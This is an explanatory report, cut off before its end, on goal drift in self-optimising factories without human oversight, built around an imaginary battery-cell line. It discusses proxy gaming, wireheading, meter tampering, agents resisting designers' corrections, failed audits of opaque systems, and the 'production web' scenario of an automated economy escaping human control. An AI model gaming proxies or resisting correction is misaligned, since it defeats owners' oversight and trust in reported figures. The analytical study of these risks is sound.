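# Goal drift in self-optimising production systems that run without people: why it can go unnoticed, why it is hard to audit, and whether it can be contained

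## What a self-optimising production system is, and where people stand in it

A self-optimising production system is a factory, or part of one, that changes its own settings, plans or priorities while it runs, in order to score better on an objective set by its owners. The owners may express the objective as targets, weights, plain-language instructions or a reward signal, which is a number that a learning program receives after each decision and is trained to increase. The software that makes the changes is called the optimiser. Optimisers already schedule jobs and adjust temperatures in ordinary plants. The harder case is a plant where the optimiser can also shift the balance between competing aims and no person takes part in the decisions.

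The worry about such plants is goal drift, an unauthorised change over time in what a system pursues. A system pursues a quantity if its decisions keep raising that quantity, at the expense of others, as circumstances change, whether or not it has wishes or intentions. A system can therefore drift while its written objective stays the same.

The example throughout this report is an imaginary battery-cell line. Its machines coat metal foil with a paste, dry it, press it, cut it and assemble it into cells, then fill the cells with electrolyte and charge them for the first time. An optimiser divides a fixed budget of machine time among output, energy saving and equipment upkeep, so every hour added to one use is taken from another. The machines make cells at full speed during output hours, run slower to draw less power during energy-saving hours, and stop for cleaning, recalibration and the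 replacement of worn parts during upkeep hours. The owners give each use a weight, a number for how much it should count, and the optimiser looks for the division with the best weighted score.

The owners want sound cells, at a tolerable cost, from a line that still works in ten years. No instrument measures that, so they rely on measurable stand-ins, or proxies: cells per hour, electricity per cell and maintenance jobs completed.

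### The layers of a plant

A factory runs on several programs, which are usually classified using ISA-95, a family of standards from the mid-1990s that ISA, the International Society of Automation, still maintains. It sorts a manufacturer's work into five levels by activity, regardless of the technology used. Level 0 is the physical process, and level 1 is the sensors and actuators attached to it. The OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a reference page from an industrial standards body, gives the time scales of the levels above: fractions of a second for control systems at level 2, seconds to days for managing production at level 3, and days to months for business planning at level 4. An optimiser can operate at any of these levels, and what it can change varies considerably between them.

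| Layer | Time scale | What an optimiser may change | On the battery-cell line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine controllers (levels 1 and 2) | Fractions of a second to seconds | Valve openings, motor speeds | Speed of the pump that feeds the coating paste |
| Supervisory control (level 2 or 3) | Seconds to minutes | The targets that machine controllers hold | Coating thickness, oven temperature |
| Production planning (level 3) | Minutes to days | Order of jobs, use of machines, timing of maintenance | The division of machine time |
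| Business planning (level 4) | Days to months | Order volumes, purchases, priorities for the plant | The weights on output, energy saving and upkeep |

Sources draw the borders between levels differently. ISA and the OPC Foundation put supervisory control and data acquisition, the software through which operators monitor and control a process, at level 3, while Control Global's *ISA95 “Levels” for Enterprise Integration* (2008) puts it at level 2.

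How the layers connect matters more than exactly where their borders lie. In *Plantwide Control*, Skogestad, Halvorsen and colleagues describe a highly automated chemical plant as a stack of layers, from scheduling over weeks down to regulatory control over seconds. Each layer computes setpoints, the values at which certain quantities should be held, and the layer below carries them out. One layer's target is therefore a decision made by the layer above. When the oven controller on the battery-cell line gets a new temperature to hold, software has changed its objective. Machines setting goals for other machines is ordinary plant engineering, and nobody would call it drift unless the change occurred at a layer whose objective was supposed to come from people.

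### Three things that go by one name

Process engineers use "self-optimising" for a technique that leaves the objective alone. Skogestad and colleagues start from a cost function J(u, d), where u stands for everything the plant can adjust and d for disturbances it cannot affect, such as a change in the raw material. Finding the true optimum at every moment would take a perfect model and a measurement of every disturbance, which is unrealistic in most plants. Their alternative is to choose a few variables, hold them at constant setpoints, and accept the resulting loss:

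L = J(u, d) − J_opt(d)

Here J_opt(d) is the lowest cost attainable under that disturbance. If the loss is acceptable, the control is "self-optimising".

One of their examples is a tank in which substance A turns into B, the desired product, and B then turns into C. The aim is the highest concentration of B. With no C in the feed, holding the concentration of A constant reduced the concentration of B by an average of 0.18 percentage points over the disturbances they tried. Holding the amount of liquid in the tank constant led to an average loss of 0.89 points. Holding the concentration of B itself constant could fail altogether, because that concentration has a maximum, and a disturbance can push the maximum below the setpoint. The engineers' skill is in choosing which variable to hold constant, and the objective J stays as they wrote it.

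Re-planning goes further because the optimiser draws up new plans as events unfold, but the priorities stay the same. *Towards the realization of dynamically adaptable manufacturing automation systems* (Harrison, Vera and Ahmad, 2021) describes a University of Warwick project on moving materials around a shop floor with mobile robots. Live data update a digital twin, a computer model of the shop floor. The twin simulates alternative schedules, an optimisation algorithm compares them, and a decision-support module presents predictions to the operators. One intended use is the assembly of battery modules and packs, the stage after cell making. On the battery-cell line, the equivalent would be drawing up a new schedule after a coating machine breaks down and scoring it with the same three weights as the old one.

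Harrison and colleagues also want such systems to serve efficiency, energy and sustainability goals together, which requires deciding how much output a given energy saving is worth. In the two techniques above, people decide this and the software works within their decision. A system that changes its own priorities makes the decision itself, and one school of engineering set out to build such systems.

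### The Paderborn definition

The school grew up around a collaborative research centre at Paderborn University in Germany, which ran from 2002 to 2013 with funding from the German Research Foundation, according to the university's *SFB 614* project page. The centre studied mechatronic systems, which combine mechanics, electronics and software. Frank, Giese and colleagues set the programme's vocabulary in 2004 in *Selbstoptimierende Systeme des Maschinenbaus*. The foreword, by the centre's spokesman Jürgen Gausemeier, defines self-optimisation as "die endogene Änderung der Ziele des Systems", the change of the system's objectives from within, in response to changed surroundings. The system then autonomously adjusts its parameters and, where necessary, its structure, which changes its behaviour. The programme kept this definition in English, with *The Paradigm of Self-optimization* referring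 to "endogenous adaptation of the system's objectives".

The formal definition is a cycle. Self-optimisation takes place in a system exactly when its elements together carry out three actions, again and again:

1. Analysing the current situation ("Analyse der Ist-Situation"). This covers the state of the system, its observations of the surroundings, stored observations and messages from other systems, along with a check on how far the system is meeting its present objectives.
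2. Determining the system's objectives ("Bestimmung der Systemziele"). The system may select from a fixed list, adjust existing objectives by degrees, or generate new ones that do not depend on the old.
3. Adapting the system's behaviour ("Anpassung des Systemverhaltens"), through new parameter values or a new arrangement of its parts.

By Frank and colleagues' definition, a system that analyses and adapts but skips the middle step, determining its objectives, is not self-optimising. This excludes the tank with its constant setpoints and a scheduler with fixed weights.

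They also separate objectives by origin. External objectives come from users, the environment or other machines. Inherent objectives express the purpose of the design, and developers build them in. Internal objectives are the ones the system is pursuing at a given moment, and it controls these itself. It can adopt them from the external and inherent objectives, or produce them by inference, calculation or even random trial. How much freedom to allow was an open question in 2004. A designer could require the system to adopt certain objectives unchanged and at high priority, or could give it complete freedom. Frank and colleagues aimed to develop guidelines for this choice.

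One of their mathematical tools handles several objective functions f₁(x), …, f_k(x) at once, where x is a list of settings. Usually no x is best for all of them, but there is a set of best compromises, the Pareto set, in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The system can compute this set and then move along it as the situation changes. For the battery-cell line, each point in the set would be one division of machine time, and moving to another point would mean changing the relative weights of output, energy saving and upkeep. Paderborn University, in its description of the project, lists as a major difficulty that objectives may contradict each other and that adapting the system for one can harm the rest.

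The programme's showpiece was RailCab, a fleet of driverless rail vehicles that run on demand, tested on a 1:2.5 scale track. Gausemeier and Kahl's *Architecture and Design Methodology of Self-Optimizing Mechatronic Systems* lists low energy demand, high travelling comfort and low noise among a vehicle's internal objectives, and explains that the vehicle may reweight such objectives, add new ones or drop old ones. Its software has three levels. A controller acts on the machinery. A "reflective operator" supervises the controller and switches its configuration. At the top level, a "cognitive operator" uses learning and model-based optimisation, and its changes reach the machinery only through the reflective operator.

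The definition could apply to factories as well as to vehicles like RailCab, though it does not show that anyone has built a factory this way. A battery-cell line that gave energy saving more weight in its own objectives when electricity became scarce would be self-optimising in the full Paderborn sense, and it would be working as designed. A change of objectives is therefore not evidence of a fault. Drift begins when the change goes beyond what the owners authorised, which is hard to judge if the authorisation is unclear. It is also hard to decide in advance which changes to allow. Gausemeier, Frank and Steffen (2006), in *Specifying the Principle Solution of Tomorrows Mechanical Engineering Products*, concede that because these systems learn, their designers "can no longer anticipate all the system's possible constellations and behaviors".

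Other engineers define autonomy more narrowly. Moniz (2013), in *Robots and humans as co-workers?*, draws on US Department of Defense reports in which an automatic system follows a path it was given and an autonomous one directs itself towards a goal. For Moniz, an autonomous system in a factory chooses its behaviour to reach "a human-directed goal". Frank and colleagues, by contrast, consider a system autonomous only if it sets its own objectives. People who agree that a plant is autonomous can therefore still disagree about whether it may change its own priorities.

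### In, on, above and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and people can stand in four positions relative to it. A person in the loop approves each decision. On the battery-cell line, a planner would sign off every new division of machine time before it took effect. With a person on the loop, the optimiser acts at once, but a supervisor watching a screen can overrule it. People above the loop set only goals and limits, such as the three weights and a minimum number of upkeep hours. When people are out of the loop, somebody still owns the plant, but nobody checks, approves or resets anything.

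Definitions of "on the loop" vary. *Human In The Loop*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, describes a person on the loop as someone who monitors an autonomous system and intervenes only in exceptional cases. *Human Agency and Oversight*, which sets out the European Union expert group's terms, also counts intervention while the system is being designed. It defines "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and adds that this is often neither possible nor desirable. In the bottom rows of the stack, for example, a valve can move several times a second, too often for a person to approve each movement.

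*AI Autonomous Governance Factory*, a preprint by Wei, recommends moving people "above the loop". Wei argues that once a manufacturing system becomes too complex for people to follow, their participation becomes a bottleneck, and that they should move from operating "on the loop" to strategic oversight above it. The proposal is based on argument and literature, with no experiment. Wei wants people to keep ultimate control and define the boundaries of value, but also wants the AI to govern "its own objectives, rules, boundaries, and risks". These aims are in tension in a way that matters for goal drift, because it is hard to say what people would still control if the AI governs the boundaries too.

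People's role in a plant usually differs from one kind of decision to another. Machine controllers have run without human approval for decades, while managers in the same company argue over every quarterly target. In Wei's comparison, people preset the rules of a "lights-out" factory and handle its exceptions, and they monitor an "unmanned" factory from a distance. The number of factories that run with nobody inside therefore does not show how many run with nobody deciding. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* points out that even where a company does keep people in the loop, the phrase rarely specifies which decisions need approval, how quickly a person must respond, or who is accountable for the result.

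### How a goal can drift

Suppose that after two years the battery-cell line gets far too little maintenance time, although nobody decided that it should. This could have happened in three ways.

In objective rewriting, the system alters the written objective itself. For example, the owners might have allowed the optimiser to adjust the objective's weights slightly each month to follow the seasons. Upkeep reduces output now and its benefits come later, perhaps after the period the optimiser's score covers, so each adjustment slightly lowers the weight on upkeep. Every adjustment is within the permitted size, but the owners never agreed to the total change.

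In proxy gaming, the written objective stays the same, but the system raises the proxy at the expense of what the proxy was meant to measure. If the line measures upkeep by maintenance jobs completed, the optimiser can fill the schedule with five-minute cleanings and keep putting off replacing a worn roller, which takes a day and counts as one job. Frank and colleagues saw this hazard in 2004, remarking in a footnote that a system that reasons about its objectives may need its basic function, such as moving, stated as an objective too, because a vehicle told only to save energy does best by standing still.

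Behavioural drift occurs when retraining, memory or accumulated context changes what the system does, without any written change or any measure that makes results look better than they are. For example, the optimiser might rely on a model that predicts wear and is retrained every month on the line's own records. As long as the crew or the robots replace parts early, those records contain hardly any breakdowns. The retrained model then predicts that breakdowns are rare, so the optimiser schedules less of the maintenance that had been preventing them, even though its weights haven't changed.

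## The argument that an autonomous industry could change its own goals

The fear that a factory could do damage by following its program goes back to the 1940s. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes a 1949 essay draft in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted factories with almost no employees that could bankrupt their owners by following orders too literally. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave the example of a bottle factory programmed to maximise productivity. The owner goes bankrupt on a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier, though the output figures would have looked excellent throughout that time.

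Wiener argued that although people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, machines act faster than people can understand them, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He was disputing the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine which people have not put into it, which many took to mean that people can always intervene and change the machine's policy. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because their nerves no longer report where their limbs are. Similarly, an owner can have a working off switch but lack the information to know when to use it.

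His evidence was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors that people had chosen, such as the pieces it would gain and how freely its pieces could move. From time to time it stopped playing, calculated from the record of earlier games which weights were most closely associated with winning, and then resumed play with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it.

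Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who taught a computer to play checkers in this way, replied in *Science* the same September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, and apart from occasional malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

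In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's position at more length. Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, and even the way they modified rules, but only after a person had shown them how. He said the machine beat him at checkers because it finished in seconds an analysis that would take a person years, and that it used no technique a person could not know. Wiener could have accepted all of this, since that difference in speed was what worried him.

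Samuel was right about where the changes come from. On the battery-cell line, the weight on upkeep falls under a rule that the owners approved, without any will or magic. But people can write a rule without foreseeing what will happen when it is applied fifty times. Checkers also made the problem look easier than it is, because the program's weights served a fixed aim, winning, and the rules of the game determine who has won. In a factory, if the optimiser adjusts its weights to suit some measurable score, nothing in the procedure checks that score against what the owners want.

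Samuel also had in mind programs whose rules somebody writes out. He acknowledged an apparent exception, an artificial brain complex enough to act independently, but guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Nobody has copied a brain, but the leading AI models today are networks of adjustable connections that learn most of what they do from data. People "put in" the data and a training procedure, and they can supply both without knowing what goals the network has learned.

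Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He also remarked that the automatic factory Wiener had pictured was "still not fully realized". The second remark greatly weakens the first, because twenty years without trouble are poor evidence about factories that nobody had yet built.

### Five premises

The bottle factory example involves a single firm whose careless owner could have looked in the warehouse. More recent writers extend the worry to a whole industry and argue that nobody would look, or that looking would not help. Their combined argument has five premises.

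1. Owners give production systems the power to adjust their own objectives. Observation of real factories can show how many have done so. Theory bears on whether a system with this power would use it or would instead protect the objective it already has.
2. Competition removes people from the decisions, because firms that wait for human approval lose business to firms that do not. The evidence here is the record of deployed systems and of how safeguards fare when they cost money.
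3. The resulting objectives exist in forms that people cannot read, such as millions of numerical parameters. Attempts to audit AI systems test this directly.
4. Performance figures stay good while the goal moves. Experiments on AI agents can show whether this happens, and studies of human supervisors can show whether anyone would notice.
5. By the time the harm shows, nobody can easily stop the system. Whether this holds depends on protective engineering and on law, and on how much else has come to rely on the system.

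If all five premises hold, an industry could start pursuing goals that no owner set, and people would find out too late to correct it cheaply. Without the first premise, the argument is weaker but can still hold, because proxy gaming and behavioural drift would remain possible. The argument depends much more on the premise about performance figures, because if output, quality or profit fell as soon as the goal changed, owners would investigate for purely commercial reasons.

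The last premise is also far weaker for one plant than for an industry. The owners of a single battery-cell line can cut the power and lose only some orders, but a country that gets its food and electricity from automated companies cannot do the same. The best-known version of the argument is about such a country.

### The production web

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies according to who is accountable. One category is harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, which the paper illustrates with a fictional story, "The Production Web".

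The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into "management assistants", which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software direct their staff, which automates most of their own jobs. One company then builds a version that does software engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant.

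Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise in nearly every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Some companies keep people at the centre of their operations but cannot match their rivals' prices. Eventually almost every company automates fully or closes.

Automated companies also do business with each other more quickly than with anyone else. A group of them in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and freight begins to trade with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything. Together, these companies supply everything they need. They form the web, a closed loop of production and consumption that could run with no outside input, though for now it also sells many cheap goods to the rest of the world.

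Each company in the web pursues a loose mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status. The software learned this objective early on by imitating human business leaders. Nobody wrote it down, and it exists only as "large and opaque networks of parameters".

Conditions then slowly change, and the web begins to do harm. Leaders in more cautious jurisdictions try to find out how the companies make so much so cheaply, but their audits turn up very little, and there is no paper trail a person can follow. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the objectives are wrong, the facilities are everywhere, well protected and necessary for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen dwindle. In the best ending, people organise a shutdown and live through decades of economic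 dislocation. In the worst, they fight the companies or die out before they can agree on a response.

Critch and Russell trace the cause more to the pattern of trade than to any single machine. Fast institutions prefer to deal with each other, people cannot agree on when to slow down, and once the companies' trade forms a closed loop, nothing in their business gives them a reason to protect human well-being.

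The companies' goals hardly change during the story, since they pursue profit and market share throughout. While they depended on human customers and workers, profit was a tolerable proxy for being useful to people, but the closed loop breaks that connection. This is closer to proxy gaming than to objective rewriting. The self-upgrading software could provide a route to objective rewriting, but Critch and Russell do not explore it. Their story therefore illustrates competition, opacity and irreversibility well, but makes little use of the power to adjust objectives.

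The story assumes that the audits fail. A second story in *TASRA* gives more detail about how that might happen. A company uses an automated system to try out new settings and keep those that attract more users. The system learns to make users cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. An employee arranges an audit by an outside non-profit, but the system is too opaque to analyse. The auditors find no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, and the company carries on. The audit fails partly because no regulation requires the system to be intelligible to an auditor. A legislature could introduce such a requirement, but it would work only if engineers knew how to build a system of this kind that complied.

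Critch and Russell's real-world precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. No single firm caused it, which supports the claim about diffuse responsibility. But people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, which counts, if anything, against the claim that nobody could stop such a system.

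### A retelling with today's machines

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter surveying AI risks, retells the production web scenario starting from automation that already exists, such as self-steering tractors and warehouse robots. In this version, companies automate one department at a time, saving money at each step, without ever deciding to automate fully. A steelmaker's purchasing software requests quotes from hundreds of suppliers. Automated suppliers answer in seconds while human sales teams take hours, so within months the software buys only from the automated ones.

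The retelling also describes the attempts at control that Critch and Russell cover only briefly. A chief executive who insists on human approval takes hours over deals that competitors close in minutes, and her shareholders revolt. When governments require human oversight, companies threaten to move to countries that do not. International agreements fail because any country that cheats gains market share. Most people do not resist, since houses and food get cheaper, and by the time the pattern is obvious, automated systems run the power grids and the water supply.

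Grey and Segerie's most useful change concerns opacity. In the original, auditors have no legible records. In the retelling, the law requires AI systems to write out their reasoning, and people can read it but cannot keep up with the data behind it. While managers are still reviewing the first batch of orders, the system places hundreds more. This is Wiener's problem of speed again, and it is harder to solve by law, because a rule requiring readable reasoning would help these managers much less than it would help the auditors in the original.

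Both versions assume that competition pushes people out, which is disputable. Burck argued in 1964 that nothing would make a company more vulnerable to smart competitors than handing over its judgement to a machine. By that reasoning, the bottle maker's rivals would have survived because they kept watching sales. This objection was strong when machines judged badly, but it weakens as software makes more decisions better than managers do. Grey and Segerie themselves provide a stronger objection. Drug companies compete fiercely but rarely cut corners on safety, because regulators, courts and buyers make it expensive, which suggests that competition removes people from decisions only where nobody penalises their removal.

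### Institutions that need people

The turning point of the production web comes when companies stop needing people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds a general thesis on that step. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human labour and thought to function, so they have to keep people alive, able and reasonably willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

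In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which reaches the buyer through farmers, shippers and baristas who are mostly looking after their own interests. The buyer can pay for it because he or she does useful work too. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and over time production shifts to serve whoever receives the money.

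The same mechanism can operate inside one plant. Suppose the battery-cell line still has a crew who refuse to work in solvent fumes and complain when a roller sounds wrong. Nobody designed the crew as a safeguard, but they limit what the plant can pursue. If the owners replace them with robots, that limit disappears even though the optimiser's weights have not changed.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe how good economic figures could hide the change. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, but have less and less influence over what the economy does. Output grows and technology advances, so the usual measures look healthy, while more and more economic activity serves AI systems' operations. In the more extreme case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic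 needs even though the economy is rich by the usual measures.

Dependence on human labour has never been a strong guarantee that a society will treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies which relied on it completely have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that this dependence sets a minimum, since a system that fails to support basic human needs eventually collapses. An automated economy might be able to keep running without meeting those needs.

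Their thesis also covers more than goal drift. They hold that making every AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, because the pressure comes from the incentives between institutions. Every factory could do exactly what its owners asked while the industry moved away from what people need. Inspecting factories one at a time would neither reveal this shift nor rule it out.

### Engineers who want machines to set goals

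Some manufacturing engineers describe the same power to set goals as progress. In *AI Agents and Agentic AI*, a review from the University of Auckland, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2025) look forward to factories run by "agentic AI", meaning systems that pursue complex objectives with little human supervision. They expect advances including "self-directed goal formulation", in which the system would adjust production objectives as markets, supplies and live operating data change. It would work out for itself how to maximise throughput, balance energy efficiency and allocate resources. The owners of the battery-cell line make nearly the same decision when they set their weights. If a supply chain broke down, the system could change the workflow, find alternative materials and rearrange deliveries "without human oversight".

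There are sound reasons to let a system change its own goals. Goal weights that made sense in January may waste a great deal of electricity in July, and a committee that meets quarterly will always correct them late. Ren and colleagues point out that today's applications each optimise one part of a factory and need people to coordinate between them, which limits how far they can grow. Wei argues for moving people above the loop for a similar reason.

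Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this is still far off. The AI agents they reviewed "remain task-oriented", optimising objectives that people have set in advance, and the full version is "an ongoing challenge". The review therefore supports the premise about adjustable objectives only as an ambition. It shows that competent engineers want to hand over this power and see doing so as the natural next step, but not that any factory has done it.

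The engineering papers and the scenarios describe largely the same behaviour in such a system, but different ways it could go wrong. Ren and colleagues list serious obstacles, including that large language models, the text-trained AI systems behind many agents, are "opaque black-box models", and that manufacturers need clear lines of responsibility so that they can audit decisions. Their list omits the possibility that a system might settle on a goal its owners would reject. It does include employees' resistance to change, which they hope to overcome with training. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need to win over reluctant employees is part of what has kept companies answerable to people. If so, a programme to remove that need would weaken this accountability, an effect that Ren and colleagues' review does not mention.

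### What a scenario can establish

Critch and Russell call the harmful turn in their story "just one way it could play out". A scenario of this kind can rebut the objection that the outcome is incoherent or would require a malicious machine. Every step in the production web follows from people and companies acting for ordinary reasons. The scenario doesn't show how often such steps would follow one another in reality, because the writer decides when an audit fails, and this story would have ended if the first audit had succeeded.

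Adding detail to a story also makes it more convincing but less probable, because every added step has to happen too. If someone gives each of the five premises a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each it is about 59 per cent, and at 50 per cent each about 3 per cent. Modest disagreements about the premises therefore lead to very large disagreements about the conclusion. The overall risk could also be higher than these calculations give, because an industry might reach the same outcome in a way that nobody has described.

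Expert opinion does not settle the matter. Grey and Segerie observe that estimates of existential risk from AI rest on theoretical argument and personal judgement about events that have never occurred. The individual estimates they collect range from 0 to 99.9 per cent and cover catastrophe of any kind, of which the production web is only one. The argument's premises are easier to study separately. Investigators can count the factories that let software change its own priorities and measure how often auditors find a deliberately hidden goal, but they cannot observe a closed industrial loop until one exists.

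## What theory says about systems that change or lose their goals

A well-known argument in AI theory suggests that a capable machine would keep its goal even if its owners allowed it to make changes. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, started from the idea that a goal-seeking system compares actions by how well their results serve its goal. Changing the goal is also an action, and it produces a future system that works towards something else, which is nearly always a bad result when judged by the present goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a book-loving system that acquires the goal of burning books through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. Omohundro called goal protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it.

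If this is right, optimisers should rewrite their objectives less often as they improve. The most capable optimiser still may not be the safest one for the battery-cell line, because the argument only covers systems that work out the consequences of changing themselves, and it doesn't help if the goal was wrong in the first place.

Omohundro also allowed three exceptions. A system might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored goal, or might delete part of a goal that takes up too much memory. The third exception, which is more relevant to business, is that a system in a conflict can gain by adopting a goal of retaliation and letting its opponent know. For example, a factory's purchasing software might commit to punishing late suppliers even at a loss, which could deter lateness but also start a dispute that the owners never authorised.

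### Three ways to score a change of objective

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised Omohundro's argument mathematically and looked for the cases where it fails. Their agent has a utility function, which gives a number between 0 and 1 to each step of its history, and a policy, the rule by which it picks its next action. Each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate this power by letting the agent make any change to itself at any time.

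A numerical example for the battery-cell line helps show how their three types of agent differ. Suppose the optimiser divides nine hours of machine time into x hours for output, y for energy saving and z for upkeep. Each use is worth the square root of its hours, because the first hour does more good than the ninth. If the owners give each use a weight of 1, the best division is (3, 3, 3), which is worth 3√3, or about 5.20. Now suppose the optimiser can change the weights, as long as they still add up to 3.

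A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it gains by switching to a function that is easy to satisfy. On the battery-cell line, it could put the whole weight of 3 on output and spend all nine hours on output, for a score of 3 × √9 = 9. That plan scores only 3 by the owners' weights. Everitt and colleagues prove that when a hedonistic agent can choose any function, an optimal move is to adopt one that gives everything the maximum score. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility permanently to 1.

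An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function but assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now. It therefore predicts the same future whether or not it changes itself, so it is indifferent and may change itself by accident. An ignorant optimiser might delete the file that stores its upkeep weight to free some memory, because it expects upkeep to continue regardless.

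A *realistic* agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how a changed version of itself would act. It compares 3 with 5.20 and does not change the weights. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is equally good by the original utility function. It may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster.

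This supports Omohundro, but only under strict conditions. The agent must optimise perfectly and know which actions would change it. Its utility function and its beliefs about the world must not depend on those changes. The proof covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, and it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. A realistic chess program would keep its goal of earning reward, but it might still alter the chessboard software to get the reward without winning. A realistic optimiser could likewise leave its weights alone and recalibrate the electricity meter.

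Goal protection can also work against the owners. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in the original function. It may even turn off its own ability to learn what people want, if learning would change the function. On the battery-cell line, such an optimiser would be unlikely to rewrite its objective but very likely to game a proxy permanently.

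The theorem evaluates every change by the first utility function, so it does not account for owners who change their minds. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, calls the formal results conditional and adds that developers must distinguish authorised changes in human goals from unauthorised drift. If the owners want energy saving to count for more in winter, they can write the seasonal rule into the original function, and a realistic agent will follow it. The theorem gives no such assurance for a change they think of later.

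### Small errors that grow

No real optimiser is perfect, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that a nearly perfect one might not keep its goal nearly as well as a perfect one would. They study an agent whose choices are always within a small amount ε of the best available, measured in total future utility. The agent discounts the future, so utility that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1.

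Discounting creates the opening for drift. A large loss far in the future looks tiny today, so an agent that tolerates tiny losses may accept a change to itself that will cause the large one. At step t, the expected loss from such changes can be as high as

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most utility the agent could ever collect from that point on. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this maximum is 10, and the possible loss begins at 0.01, a thousandth of the maximum. It then grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches the maximum at step 67. If the optimiser on the battery-cell line changed itself once a month, the guarantee would be worthless in less than six years.

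This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will perform this badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no operator ever corrects it. But their result still gives an owner reason to worry about upkeep, because its benefits come late.

Other imperfections are less dangerous. If an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too short a time horizon, its losses have a limit that does not grow over time. It still does what it judges best, and has no reason to make itself worse. The limit can still be high. With γ = 0.9, it is about 1.7 out of 10 for an error of 1 per cent in the agent's beliefs about what will happen next, and about 9.5 for an error of 10 per cent.

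This theory does not cover behavioural drift well. Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, because an agent that learns from experience by a fixed rule is still following one policy. Their theorem therefore does not apply to the wear model that the battery-cell line retrains every month. The limits on losses from wrong beliefs don't help much either, because they assume that the error stays within a fixed size, and the wear model's error can grow with each retraining.

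### When the objective leaves something out

Omohundro's talk included the example of a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its designers tell it to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. The robot has kept its goal, but its designers stated that goal badly. A separate body of theory deals with this kind of proxy gaming.

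Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when it is harmful to optimise an objective that omits something people value. They describe the world by L attributes. People's utility U rises with each attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The machine receives a proxy objective that includes only J of the attributes (J < L) and improves it step by step for as long as it can.

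Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a better score. The process would therefore not have settled.

This alone does not mean that people end up worse off, because the gains might outweigh the loss. The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually takes people's utility below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient for this guarantee. It holds, for example, in a simple class of cases where each additional unit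 of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of the four in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, utility eventually falls below its starting level.

### The battery-cell line in numbers

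The example of the nine hours of machine time illustrates how this looks from the control room. True value is √x + √y + √z, but suppose the owners measure only output and energy saving, so the optimiser's score is √x + √y. The line starts with generous upkeep, and the optimiser moves time from upkeep to output and energy saving in equal parts.

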